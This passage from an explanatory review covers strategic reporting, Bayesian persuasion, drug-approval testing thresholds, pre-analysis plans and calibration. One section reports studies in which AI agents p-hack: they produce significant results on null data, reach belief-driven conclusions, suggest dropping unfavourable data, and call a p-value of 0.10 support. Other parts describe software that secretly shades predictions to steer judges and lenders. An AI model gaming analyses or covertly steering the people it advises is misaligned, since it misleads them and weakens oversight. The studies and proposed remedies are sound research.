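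Exact reporting can't be stable here. If the judge trusted the number and added 0.1, the developer would gain by reporting 0.1 less. The judge would expect this and add 0.2, and so on. Two coarse reports can be stable, with "low" for needs below 0.7 and "high" for needs above it. After "low" the judge expects a need of 0.35 and orders 0.45, and after "high" the judge orders 0.95. For a defendant who needs 0.7, both orders miss the developer's ideal by 0.25. The developer prefers the order that follows "low" when the need is below 0.7 and the order that follows "high" when it is above, and so has no reason to misreport. A reporter can shade an exact number to move the decision slightly, but with only two reports, any lie moves it by 0.5.

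In this example, a third report is impossible. If the developer and the judge differed by only 0.02, up to five reports would be possible, and if they differed by 0.25 or more, no report would carry information. Reports can also be uninformative at any level of disagreement, because the developer has no reason to make them informative if the judge ignores them.

### Shaded risk scores

Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), in *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, apply such models to developers who alter predictions to steer decisions. For instance, a developer who thinks judges jail too many people might lower the risk scores. Cowgill and Stevenson conclude that this removes information from the scores and can lead judges to ignore them.

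Suppose half of all defendants will reoffend with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.4, and a judge detains anyone whose risk is above 0.2. With honest scores, the judge detains half of them. A developer who wants everyone released gives everyone a score of 0.1. Once the judge realizes this, the score carries no information, so the judge uses the average risk of 0.25 and detains everyone. A developer who could commit to a labeling rule would do much better by announcing that the label "low risk" covers all the safer defendants and half of the others. People with that label have an average risk of exactly 0.2, so the judge releases three quarters of all defendants. Cowgill and Stevenson's warning therefore applies to secret or discretionary shading of scores, and much less to a coarse label with a published definition.

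Shading also works on a judge who doesn't react to it. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) considers a loan manager who treats high probabilities as lower than they are, so that a reported 0.8 leads to the decision appropriate for 0.67. Software that has learned this habit can report 0.94, and the manager then decides as if the chance were 0.8. A judge who is more lenient to women would get a lower number for a woman than for a man with the same true value. The software can learn such habits from past decisions made with honest reports, provided it has seen different reports for people who looked alike to the judge. It can't change the sentence of a judge who punishes murder harshly whatever the report.

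Xu and Dean consider a decision-maker who catches on, and let the two sides take turns adjusting. Suppose a manager wants to treat every applicant's odds of repayment as double what they are. For an applicant with a true probability of 0.5, the software lowers its report to 0.33, which the doubling turns back into 0.5. When the manager works this out and starts multiplying the odds by four, the software lowers its report to 0.20. In the next round, it reports 0.11. After ten rounds, even an applicant with a true probability of 0.9 gets a report below 0.01. A manager who knows the formula can in principle still recover the true probability from the exact number, but on a screen that shows two decimals, nearly every applicant looks the same.

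When both sides choose at the same time, Xu and Dean obtain Crawford and Sobel's result, in which the software reports only an interval. They find this limit somewhat reassuring because they worry about what they call "accountability laundering", where a developer secretly controls the decisions and the judge takes the blame.

Cowgill and Stevenson's *Online Appendix to Algorithmic Social Engineering* lists cases in which altering predictions might work. The most important case is when the data are biased. Developers have no reliable records of crimes, so they train their models on arrests or convictions. If the police arrest offenders from one group more often than equally guilty offenders from another, the model overstates the first group's risk. Correcting this makes the scores more accurate, which helps judges whatever their preferences.

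The two other exceptions are weaker. Algorithmic advice might change what judges want, but Cowgill and Stevenson know of no research that measures this, and they expect career judges to have settled views. Judges might also fail to notice the shading, but they could learn of it without studying the statistics, since advocates of new algorithms often announce their goals in public. Penalizing judges who depart from a recommendation is a different kind of policy because it changes their incentives, not their information.

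Cowgill and Stevenson recommend keeping predictions separate from preferences. A team that estimates risk would then have no say over how lenient the courts should be, and any policy of leniency would be stated openly.

### When the decision-maker knows something the model does not

Xu and Dean assume that the judge has no private information. If that were true, an organization with good software could automate its decisions. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies an organization whose staff have information the model lacks but don't share the organization's preferences. The organization designs the model's predictions and then chooses, case by case, whether to act on a prediction or let a member of staff decide. Child protection services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, work somewhat like this. They automatically investigate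 maltreatment reports whose risk score is high enough and leave the rest to a social worker, who sees the score.

Suppose a bank has lender A's payoffs and wants to lend whenever the probability of repayment is at least 1/2. Its loan officer takes the blame for defaults and, like lender B, lends only when the probability is at least 2/3. The model gives an applicant a 0.75 probability of repaying. The officer also interviews the applicant and forms a good or bad impression. This impression is equally likely to be right for people who will repay and people who won't. If the bank lends without asking the officer, it expects to gain 0.50.

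| How often the officer's impression is right | Probability of repayment after a bad interview | Bank's gain if the officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.55 |

At 55%, the officer lends even after a bad interview. At 65%, a bad interview lowers the probability to 0.62, where the officer refuses but the bank would still lend, so keeping the officer in the loop makes the decisions worse. At 80%, the bank would also refuse after a bad interview, so it gains from the officer's knowledge. Xu proves more generally that handing over the decision helps if and only if the two possible posteriors lie on opposite sides of both parties' thresholds. The table also shows that a somewhat better-informed officer can be worse for the bank than a poorly informed one.

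Xu's results on the design of the model show that adding a model can lower the bank's gain, even when the bank is free to use the predictions as it likes. For example, suppose an officer is right 80% of the time and half of applicants repay. Without a model, the officer lends after good interviews and the bank gains 0.30 per applicant. The bank then buys a model that gives a third of applicants a repayment probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.3. The bank lends to the first group automatically. The officer never lends to the second group, because a good interview raises their probability only to 0.63. The bank's gain falls to 0.27 per applicant.

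The best design withholds some information. If the model gives the lower report to about 12% of the strong applicants, that report implies a probability of 1/3, and a good interview raises it to exactly 2/3. The officer then lends after good interviews, and the bank gains 0.33. The higher report stays as informative as the technology allows, but the lower one becomes less informative. In Xu's model, the best design is either the most informative one or a one-sided one like this, except in a borderline case where the best prediction reveals nothing.

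Xu suggests that such conflicts explain why people who use accurate algorithms often do worse than the algorithms alone. The theorems show that harmful cases exist whenever preferences differ and the human's information is imperfect, but not how common those cases are. Misreading a prediction could also produce the same pattern. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Xu takes this to mean that a human must decide every case, although a person can oversee a system without doing that. A bank also has simpler remedies, such as no longer blaming officers for defaults on loans that were reasonable risks, but Xu's model excludes payments that depend on results.

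The bank could limit the officer's choices instead of the officer's information. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) proves that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent for certain classes of problem. The manager faces the same trade-off in both, because more freedom lets a biased employee use more knowledge but leaves the manager with less control.

### Where commitment comes from

Sometimes the commitment comes from the law. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, which requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Prosecutors already want to disclose the rest. In other settings, the reporter fixes a procedure in advance, as when a school adopts a coarse grading scale or an agency decides how to score hospitals. Major medical journals will consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered its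 design before enrolling patients.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a reporter who can withhold results but not falsify them gets the same outcome as one who promises to reveal everything, as long as the reader knows which investigation took place. A reader who knows that a test happened can draw conclusions from the reporter's silence.

Published code can play this part for algorithmic advice if the developer can't secretly replace it and an auditor can compare it with the reports people actually received. The broker's rule would be awkward to audit because it uses a lottery. If an applicant from the 0.4 group received the report "approve", an auditor couldn't tell whether the broker picked that person by lottery or as a favour. The auditor would have to count the reports for many applicants to detect favouritism.

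Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Information Design*, point out that optimal rules often have this defect, and that even those without a lottery can be bizarre. In one of their examples, a school turns grade averages between 0 and 100 into letters. Its best rule gives an A to students above 77.5 and also to those below 2.5, which works because employers still find the average A student just good enough. No school would publish such a rule, so Chen and colleagues consider rules that cut the scale into intervals and report which interval a case falls in. When the reporter's payoff depends only on the average the reader infers, the best interval rule always achieves at least half the payoff of the best unrestricted rule with the same number of reports, and at least two thirds if all values are equally likely.

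In the loan example, the simple rule does much better than this guarantee. Reporting "above or below 50%" gets the broker loans for 50% of applicants, compared with 56.25% under the best rule. Lender B gains 0.05 per applicant, compared with nothing under the best rule. If lenders had to be able to audit the rule, the broker would lose a ninth of the loans, and B would gain half as much as under full disclosure.

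Repeated use is another source of commitment. B could count the reports and stop lending if more than 56.25% of them are "approve". This works because the broker earns the same fee on every loan, so it would gain nothing by swapping a good applicant for a bad one. It would fail if the broker's fees were higher for risky borrowers. Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, credits Lin and Liu with using the overall frequency of messages to enforce commitment. B could also track repayments, but that alone wouldn't protect its profit. The broker's rule passes the repayment test, since exactly two thirds of the approved applicants repay, and a broker might go slightly further, departing from calibration by too little for B to detect.

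### Readers who do not follow Bayes' rule

The analysis so far assumes that the decision-maker updates correctly. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, report that de Clippel and Zhang extended concavification in 2022 to many systematic distortions of Bayes' rule. A reporter who knows which belief the decision-maker will form in place of each correct posterior can work out the resulting action, redraw v as a function of the correct posterior, and use the envelope as before.

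Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use a simple distortion in which the reader moves only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. A reader who should act at a threshold t then acts only when the correct posterior reaches

μ₀ + (t − μ₀)/α.

The table below shows how the broker's best rule changes for lender B, who has a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 2/3. The first row adds a lender who overreacts, a case Pan and colleagues don't consider.

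| α | Correct posterior B needs before it lends | Applicants who get a loan | B's true gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.633 | 64% | −0.06 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.667 | 56% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.708 | 46% | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.778 | 28% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0% | 0 |

A moderately stubborn lender does better than one who reasons correctly, because the broker has to offer stronger evidence. A very stubborn lender demands stronger evidence than the model can provide, since even the best applicants repay with probability 0.8. A lender who overreacts loses money, as Whitmeyer's did.

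The broker may not know α, and learns about it only by seeing whether B lends. Pan and colleagues ask how many loans the broker loses while finding out. An obvious method is to try a middling value of α and keep halving the range of possible values, which loses a number of loans that grows like log T, where T is the number of rounds. But an error in one direction loses far more loans than an error in the other. If the broker offers slightly stronger evidence than B needs, B still lends and the broker loses only the few extra applicants it could have included, whereas if the evidence is slightly too weak, B refuses everyone.

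The better method starts from the cautious end and relaxes the evidence in small steps until B refuses. It then returns to the last step that worked and continues with steps the square of the previous size, which are much smaller. Its total loss grows only like log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate. Their model assumes that α never changes, but a lender who knew that the broker was experimenting would have a reason to act more stubborn than it was, since the table shows how much it can gain by doing so.

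Sood and Best study a reader who knows nothing about the reporting rule and has to learn what each report means from a record of past cases. This reader is harder to exploit than one who reasons perfectly. Suppose lender B looks up the last 300 applicants with the report "approve" and follows the next such report only if at least 200 of them repaid. Under the broker's best rule, exactly two thirds of these applicants repay on average, so the record meets the lender's threshold only a little more than half the time. Under the rule "above 50%", 70% repay on average, and the record meets the threshold about 91% of the time. As a result, about 30% of applicants get loans under the rule that was optimal against a perfect reasoner, compared with about 45% under the more honest rule.

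Sampling error therefore pushes the reporter to reveal more. In the prosecutor's problem, Sood and Best prove that the judge does best with a finite record. More data would help the judge if the reporting rule were fixed, but as the record grows, the prosecutor can move closer to the rule that leaves the judge with no gain. With unlimited data, the judge gains nothing, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

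A short record of past cases can also lead a helpful reporter to reveal less. In one of Sood and Best's examples, both parties want the same thing, there are four equally likely states, and the reader has seen only four past cases. Sending a separate report for each state gives them an expected payoff of about −0.09, because the reader often receives a report they have never seen before and has to fall back on a default action. Sending the same report every time gives them 0.11.

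### Readers who plan for the worst

Rosenthal's reader sees unlimited data but has no prior, considers every explanation consistent with the disclosed data, and picks the action whose worst case is least bad. Suppose a researcher has data on 1,000 patients, half of them treated, and a policymaker must choose one policy for everybody.

| Patients | Untreated: recovered | Treated: recovered |
|---|---|---|
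| Severe cases | 0 of 400 | 0 of 100 |
| Mild cases | 50 of 100 | 100 of 400 |
| All | 50 of 500 | 100 of 500 |

Within each severity group, doctors assigned treatment without regard to how a patient would respond. The treatment halves the recovery rate among mild cases, and severe cases never recover with or without it. If the researcher discloses the whole table, the policymaker sees that 25% of all patients would recover without treatment and 12.5% with it.

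If the researcher discloses only the last row, the disclosed numbers are true, but the policymaker has to guess at the rest. In the worst case for no treatment, the 50 untreated patients who recovered were the only people in the population who could have recovered without it, a recovery rate of 5%. By the same reasoning, the worst-case recovery rate with treatment is 10%, so the policymaker chooses the treatment.

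Rosenthal proves that a researcher can steer such a policymaker to any action, whatever the truth, if and only if all actions have the same worst possible payoff. Choices between treatments meet this condition because, whichever treatment the policymaker picks, it is possible in principle that nobody recovers. The researcher needs to hide only one dimension of the data. Knowing the researcher's motives doesn't protect the policymaker, because the researcher can choose a disclosure that would have been the researcher's best choice under every explanation the policymaker still considers possible.

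The result depends heavily on how cautious the policymaker is. A policymaker with a prior would ask why the researcher left out severity, and might well guess. Even a cautious one could refuse to act on a study that omits variables the researcher is known to have measured. Similarly, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that researchers specify, before they see which group did better, how they will adjust for patients' characteristics.

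## Testing and publishing when the analyst has a stake

Regulators and journals can set rules in advance for what they accept from an analyst who has a stake in their decision. They can set a significance level, ban biased estimates, or require the analyst to file a plan before seeing the data. Several economists and statisticians have derived these rules from the conflict of interest between the analyst and the regulator or journal, whereas textbooks usually justify them as good practice for an analyst working alone.

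### The price of a false positive

A trial result is significant at the 5% level if a useless drug would produce a result at least as good no more than 5% of the time. Regulators usually fix this error rate first and only then consider how many effective drugs would fail. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, justifies this order by looking at who applies for approval. In his model, a company profits from approval even if its drug is harmful, knows more about the drug than the regulator does, and pays for the trial. Without such a conflict of interest, the order is hard to defend because, as Tetenov notes, a decision-maker acting alone would balance the two kinds of error.

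*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and that a useless drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to get back 5% of that, or $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to get back $50 million and runs it. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

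In general, let C be the cost of the trial, R the profit from approval and α the chance that a useless drug passes. Testing a useless drug brings an average gain of αR − C, so the regulator deters it when

α ≤ C/R.

The highest safe level is 10% for the less valuable drug and 1% for the valuable one. The 5% test is therefore too lax for the valuable drug and stricter than necessary for the other, where it rejects effective drugs without adding any deterrence.

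To apply this rule, the regulator must know the cost and the profit but not how many useless drugs the companies have. Bates and colleagues prove that a rule gives the best worst-case result if and only if it makes useless drugs unprofitable to test. If testing them were profitable, a large enough supply of useless drugs would leave the public worse off than if the regulator approved nothing.

A regulator could also cap a company's profit according to the strength of the evidence that its drug works. One measure of that evidence is an e-value, which is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug is useless. If the cap is the trial's cost, C, multiplied by an e-value, a useless drug can't earn more on average than the trial cost. A company free to choose among all such caps would pick an all-or-nothing one, under which it earns R if the trial passes a conventional test at level C/R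 and nothing otherwise.

Bates and colleagues assume that companies know whether their own drugs work, and the argument is much weaker if they are unsure. Suppose approval is worth $100 million, a trial costs $10 million and the regulator sets the level at 10%. A company that gives its drug a 1% chance of working expects the trial to bring in $10.7 million, so it goes ahead. If every applicant were like this one, more than nine in ten approved drugs would be useless. At the 5% level, a company would go ahead only if it gave its drug at least about a 7% chance. A regulator facing companies like these should therefore set the level below C/R. Risk-averse companies are easier to deter, but some with effective drugs will stay away too. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) lists several later papers that add risk aversion or a mix of different companies to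 the model.

### One trial or two

Tetenov calculates that C/R is around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that precedes approval. A 15% threshold would be much looser than regulators' usual standard, but profits vary enormously between drugs. Bates and colleagues compare three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) requirements, assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total. Dividing this cost by a placebo's chance of passing under each version gives the profit above which it pays to test a placebo.

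| Requirement | Chance that a useless drug passes | Testing it pays if approval is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| At least one significant trial out of two | 4.94% | $1 billion |

In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that the agency would by default require one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, put the chance that an inert substance passes at 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two, and the cost of a trial at $30 million to $150 million. If approval depended only on passing one trial, testing a useless drug would be profitable on average once approval was worth more than 40 times the trial's cost, or $1.2 billion to $6 billion.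 If it depended on passing two, approval would have to be worth about $49 billion to $246 billion, even though a company could skip the second trial if the first failed and so would pay for little more than one on average.

Prasad and Makary reply to critics that requiring two trials made sense when developers tested inert substances, and that developers now understand their drugs much better. In Tetenov's model, however, the number of inert substances that companies test depends on the standard for approval. Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development, and the model predicts one too, but some of the new applicants would be companies that the second trial used to deter. Their number depends heavily on how hard the confirmatory evidence is to produce. If only one useless drug in ten could produce it, approval would have to be worth ten times as much before a company could expect to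 profit from testing a drug it knew was useless. The change in practice may also be smaller than the announcement suggests, since *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that one had been the most common number of studies behind an approval since 2017.

### Why require unbiased estimates?

Many reports contain an estimate rather than the result of a test. In a randomized trial, an analyst can often make the estimated effect more precise by adjusting for characteristics such as age or past earnings. If a journal allows any adjustment, the analyst can choose the one that gives the answer they prefer, but banning adjustments wastes the analyst's knowledge of which ones are useful. Spiess (2017), in *Optimal Estimation when Researcher and Social Preferences are Misaligned*, looks for a restriction that avoids both problems.

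Suppose the true effect is τ, but the analyst wants the estimate T to be close to some other value t. With no restriction, the analyst would simply report t. The journal can instead require an unbiased estimator, one that averages to τ over all the ways in which the trial might have assigned people to treatment. The analyst's average loss is then

E[(T − t)²] = Var(T) + (τ − t)².

The analyst can't change the second term and can only reduce the variance, which is exactly what the journal wants.

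Spiess illustrates this with a worker who would earn $1,190 if offered job training and $1,080 if not, so the effect of the offer is $110. A coin toss decides who gets the offer, and the analyst sees only one of the two figures. To estimate the effect, the analyst guesses the worker's earnings from other people's data, subtracts the guess from the actual earnings and doubles the result, reversing the sign if the worker got no offer. A guess of $1,000 produces an estimate of either $380 or −$160, which average to $110. A guess of $1,135 produces $110 either way. Even an analyst who wants to report $500 does better with the second guess, because the average squared distance between the estimate and $500 is 152,100, compared with 225,000 for the first.

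The guess about a worker must not use that worker's own earnings or assignment. Spiess proves that every unbiased estimator is equivalent to adjusting people's outcomes with guesses of this kind. A research team can therefore search freely for good adjustments, as long as it first divides the data among its members and each member makes guesses only for people whose results they haven't seen.

The result depends on what the analyst wants, and journals often reward passing a threshold. Suppose the analyst gains only if the estimate exceeds $300. The good guess always gives $110, which is too low, while the poor guess gives $380 half the time, so this analyst prefers the less precise estimate. Spiess stated in the working paper that unbiasedness aligns the two parties' preferences, but says in the *Econometrica* version (Spiess, 2025) only that it can align them.

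Gelman (2015), in *Unbiasedness*, objects that unbiased methods can lead to extreme and implausible claims, and that they stop being unbiased once researchers select which analyses to report. Readers can deal with implausible estimates by interpreting them for themselves, as the governments did with a negative estimate for deworming drugs. Selective reporting remains a problem unless the analyst commits to a single estimator.

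The theorem also requires random assignment. Economists often fit models to other kinds of data by choosing a few summary statistics, called moments, for the model to match. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) proves that the choice of moments can make any parameter value the unique solution, often with little increase in the reported standard error. A ban on bias gives little protection against this. The paper discusses committing to the moments in advance as one remedy.

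### Plans filed before the data

Analysts can choose how to calculate an estimate, as in Spiess's model, but they can also leave results out. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models an analyst who can hide results but can't falsify them. The decision-maker doesn't know which results exist, so the analyst can always claim that a missing experiment never took place.

Suppose a researcher may run the same experiment at two sites, and a decision-maker tests at the 5% level whether the effect is positive. If the decision-maker treats the reported sites as the only ones, the researcher reports the first, the second or both, whichever looks best. When both sites produce data, a treatment with no effect passes the test about 11% of the time. With ten possible sites, Kasy and Spiess estimate that this rises to nearly 50%. The decision-maker could insist on seeing results from all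 ten, but some sites usually produce no data, so the test would detect a real effect less than 5% of the time.

A pre-analysis plan solves this problem. The researcher names any valid 5% test before seeing the data, and the decision-maker assumes the worst about any missing result that the test needs. A researcher who knows that only sites 3 and 7 will be running can name a test that uses just those two. Kasy and Spiess prove that this procedure gives the best chance of detecting a real effect while keeping false positives to 5%. Without a plan, the decision-maker can't use the researcher's advance knowledge, because a researcher who names the sites afterwards will name the ones that came out well. A plan is unnecessary if the two want the same thing or the researcher has no private information.

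Critics of pre-analysis plans say that the plans take too much work to write, and Kasy and Spiess leave this work out of their model. Their case study suggests that a simple plan can sometimes do nearly as well as a complicated one. To design a test for two treatments, they used experts' forecasts of how various incentives affect effort. When the researcher knew that both treatments would run, the best test detected an effect 52% of the time and a standard textbook test 50%. When the researcher was unsure which would run, the figures were 32% and 26%. The model also leaves out the researcher's reputation and reviewers, who can ask for missing results.

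If the report recommends a policy, the plan needs to cover more than a test. Opocher suggests that researchers state beforehand which policies they will consider, how they will measure welfare, and what rule will turn the estimates into a recommendation.

### Which findings deserve attention?

Some journals now accept studies based on their plans and publish the results whatever they are. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, argue that this is not the best rule for readers who need to make a decision. In their model, publishing a study has a downside, such as taking attention away from other studies. The public follows a default policy if it reads nothing new, so a study that leaves that policy unchanged isn't worth publishing.

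Suppose the public must set a tax rate, and its loss is the squared distance between the rate it sets and the ideal rate. Its prior for the ideal rate, measured from the current rate, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A study with a standard error of 1 moves the best guess halfway from 0 to the study's estimate, and the benefit of publishing it is the square of that move. If the benefit must exceed 0.25 to justify publication, the journal should publish estimates above 1 or below −1. For a yes-or-no decision, it should publish only results that change the default decision and bring enough benefit to justify publication.

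This rule doesn't correspond to any significance level. Estimates that each lie two standard errors from the prior mean can move the best guess by different amounts. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 moves it to 1. An estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25 moves it to only 0.47, because the estimate is close to what the public already believed. An estimate of 8 with a standard error of 4 also moves it to 0.47, because the estimate is noisy. The journal should publish only the first of these three.

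A record of only the most useful findings misleads readers who take the estimates at face value. In the tax example, if the true value is 0.5 and every study has a standard error of 1, the published estimates average 1.09. Frankel and Kasy prove that standard inference fails for published studies whenever the chance of publication depends on the estimate. A reader who holds the right prior and halves each estimate avoids this problem, because the journal selected on a number that the reader can see. But that reader must also draw inferences when nothing is published. If a journal publishes only good news about a job-training programme, the lack of any publication is mild evidence against the programme.

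Null results can also be valuable when more evidence is expected, because publishing a precise null result can keep the public from overreacting to a noisy study later.

A journal that publishes surprising findings also rewards researchers for producing them, but Frankel and Kasy state that their model leaves out researchers' incentives. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) extend the problem to researchers who choose whether to run a study, how to design it and whether to manipulate the findings. McCloskey and Michaillat, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, keep the significance test but raise the critical value so that false positives occur at the intended rate after researchers have adapted to it. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, would drop the threshold and have editors rely on the other criteria they already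 use. For decisions, he recommends weighing costs and benefits, which is also how Frankel and Kasy set their cut-off.

Part of the conflict comes from asking one journal both to record every result and to highlight the surprising ones. Kasy (2021) argues that published research has several legitimate aims and that reformers should say which they have in mind. A public archive could do the recording and leave the highlighting to selective journals. Frankel and Kasy would publish everything if publication used no resources, and storage space is much less scarce than readers' attention.

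### When another analysis costs $1.68

The cost of research also determines how strict each test should be when an analyst runs many. Suppose a company tests m useless products at level α and gains R from each one that passes, so it expects to gain mαR. If the whole project costs C however many products it tests, deterring the company requires α ≤ C/(mR). This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. If each test costs C, the total cost is mC, and the limit for a single test, C/R, is enough. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, prove more generally that such corrections are appropriate to the extent that costs don't rise with the number of hypotheses.

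AI agents have made extra analyses cheap. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, report that one of their agents tried 100 statistical models while analysing a dataset, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. If each $1.68 bought a single independent test at the 5% level, a false positive would cost about $34 on average, and searching for one would be profitable whenever it was worth more than that. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) assumes that the cost of further attempts rises without limit, so researchers eventually stop. Agents let them continue for longer. They also make it harder to adjust the significance threshold for repeated attempts. A researcher who tries ten independent analyses at the 5% level has a 40% chance of a false positive. Lowering the level to 0.5% brings this back to 5%, but only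 if the researcher doesn't respond by trying more analyses.

Agents will also search for a favorable result without being told to cheat. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Miao and colleagues told agents only which side of a scientific debate to believe and asked for a rigorous analysis. On a question about immigration and support for welfare, agents with opposite beliefs reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

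The effect is smaller in some settings. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents were told to choose the defensible result closest to a hypothesis. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. The first agent's written verdicts changed more than its estimates did, and one run counted a p-value of 0.10 as support. A reader who saw only the verdict would have been less well informed than one who saw the numbers.

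Reviewers can't reliably catch this kind of selection. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the agents' analyses passed a review by another AI system, and a majority of human experts approved 78% of a smaller sample. Each analysis was defensible on its own, and the reviewers couldn't see the alternatives. Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses. Of the results that human teams had reported on immigration, 13.5% were among the most extreme 5% by this measure.

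An agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore run it repeatedly on subsamples of the data and divide how often it chooses the same analysis when the p-value looks good by how often it chooses that analysis overall. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the factor by which selection has inflated the chance of a small p-value. If the ratio is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this correction brings the false-positive rate close to 5%. The method assumes that the researcher wrote the instructions without looking at the data, so it can't correct for someone who reads the first answer and asks for another.

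Records of AI agents' work can make it harder for analysts to hide unfavourable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose agent sometimes suggested dropping days with unfavourable readings. The company now audits completed sessions for requests to drop such days. In Kasy and Spiess's model, analysts can hide results because nobody else knows which ones exist. A complete log lets others see which results exist, but only if the analyst has no access to another agent whose work isn't logged.

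Pre-analysis plans have a similar weakness when researchers use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels, as they often do. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that, for 94.4% of hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. A researcher can try combinations in private and then file a plan for one that gave a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to running the analysis on the next model to come out, which they can't have tried in advance.

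## What calibrated predictions guarantee

A lender who buys predictions from a credit bureau rarely sees how the bureau produced them, but can check later how many applicants repaid. The predictions are calibrated if 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of repaying did repay, and the same holds for every other probability the bureau uses. A reader who knows nothing else about the cases can safely act on calibrated predictions without adjusting them, but the predictions may not be informative.

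### Taking a prediction at face value

Let κ(p) be the share of applicants with prediction p who repay. Predictions are calibrated if κ(p) = p for every p that the model issues. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the stated and the true frequency:

ECE = E|κ(p) − p|

The average weights each prediction by how often the model issues it.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. A decision-maker gets U(a, 1) from action a if the applicant repays and U(a, 0) if not. Somebody who takes p at face value chooses the action that maximizes

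p U(a, 1) + (1 − p) U(a, 0).

If the predictions are calibrated, a share p of the applicants with prediction p repay, so the expression is also the average payoff that action a actually earns on them. The chosen action is therefore the best one for that group. This is true for every prediction, so no other way of turning the predictions into actions earns more. The decision-maker doesn't need a prior or knowledge of the reporting rule.

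Conversely, predictions are calibrated if no decision-maker, whatever their payoffs, could gain by responding to them differently. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Foster and Vohra (1997). Any miscalibration therefore harms some possible decision-maker. For example, if loans given a 70% chance of repayment are repaid only 60% of the time, a lender who needs a repayment rate of 65% makes loans it should refuse.

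Other lenders may not be affected. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a model that predicts a probability of 0.4 for half of all cases and 0.6 for the other half, when the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. Its ECE is 0.2. Lender A, whose threshold is 1/2, loses nothing, because each prediction is on the same side of 1/2 as the true frequency. Lender B, whose threshold is 2/3, refuses everyone and misses an average gain of 0.2 per applicant.

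Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss as the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose because of miscalibration. They prove that it lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE. Lender B's payoffs run from −2 to 1, a range three times as wide, so B loses at most 6 × ECE per applicant because of miscalibration.

### Calibrated but unhelpful

A bureau that predicts a 50% chance of repaying for every applicant is perfectly calibrated, since half of all applicants repay. But neither lender can earn anything from its predictions.

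The broker's best rule for lender B also becomes calibrated if the broker reports 67% instead of "approve" and about 29% instead of "refuse", which are the true repayment rates of the two groups. B's best option is to believe these numbers, but it still earns nothing. Any reporting rule becomes calibrated if the reporter labels each report with the correct posterior, so we can't use calibration to tell whether a rule helps the reader or only the reporter.

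Calibration does protect B from a worse outcome, in which the broker reports 67% for every applicant. A broker without commitment would like to do this, but only half of all applicants repay, so the ECE would be 0.17 and B would see the discrepancy in its records. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, describe calibration as a weaker and more practical form of commitment. The reporter may produce the numbers in any way, as long as they match the frequencies, and the reader doesn't have to work out what each report means.

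### Checking calibration with limited data

No finite record can show that predictions are perfectly calibrated, and a naive check can be badly wrong. In an example from Bairaktari and colleagues, a calibrated model's predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, with so many decimals that no number appears twice. The check therefore compares each prediction with a single outcome, either 0 or 1. The measured expected calibration error (ECE) averages about 0.48 however many cases are collected, although the true ECE is zero.

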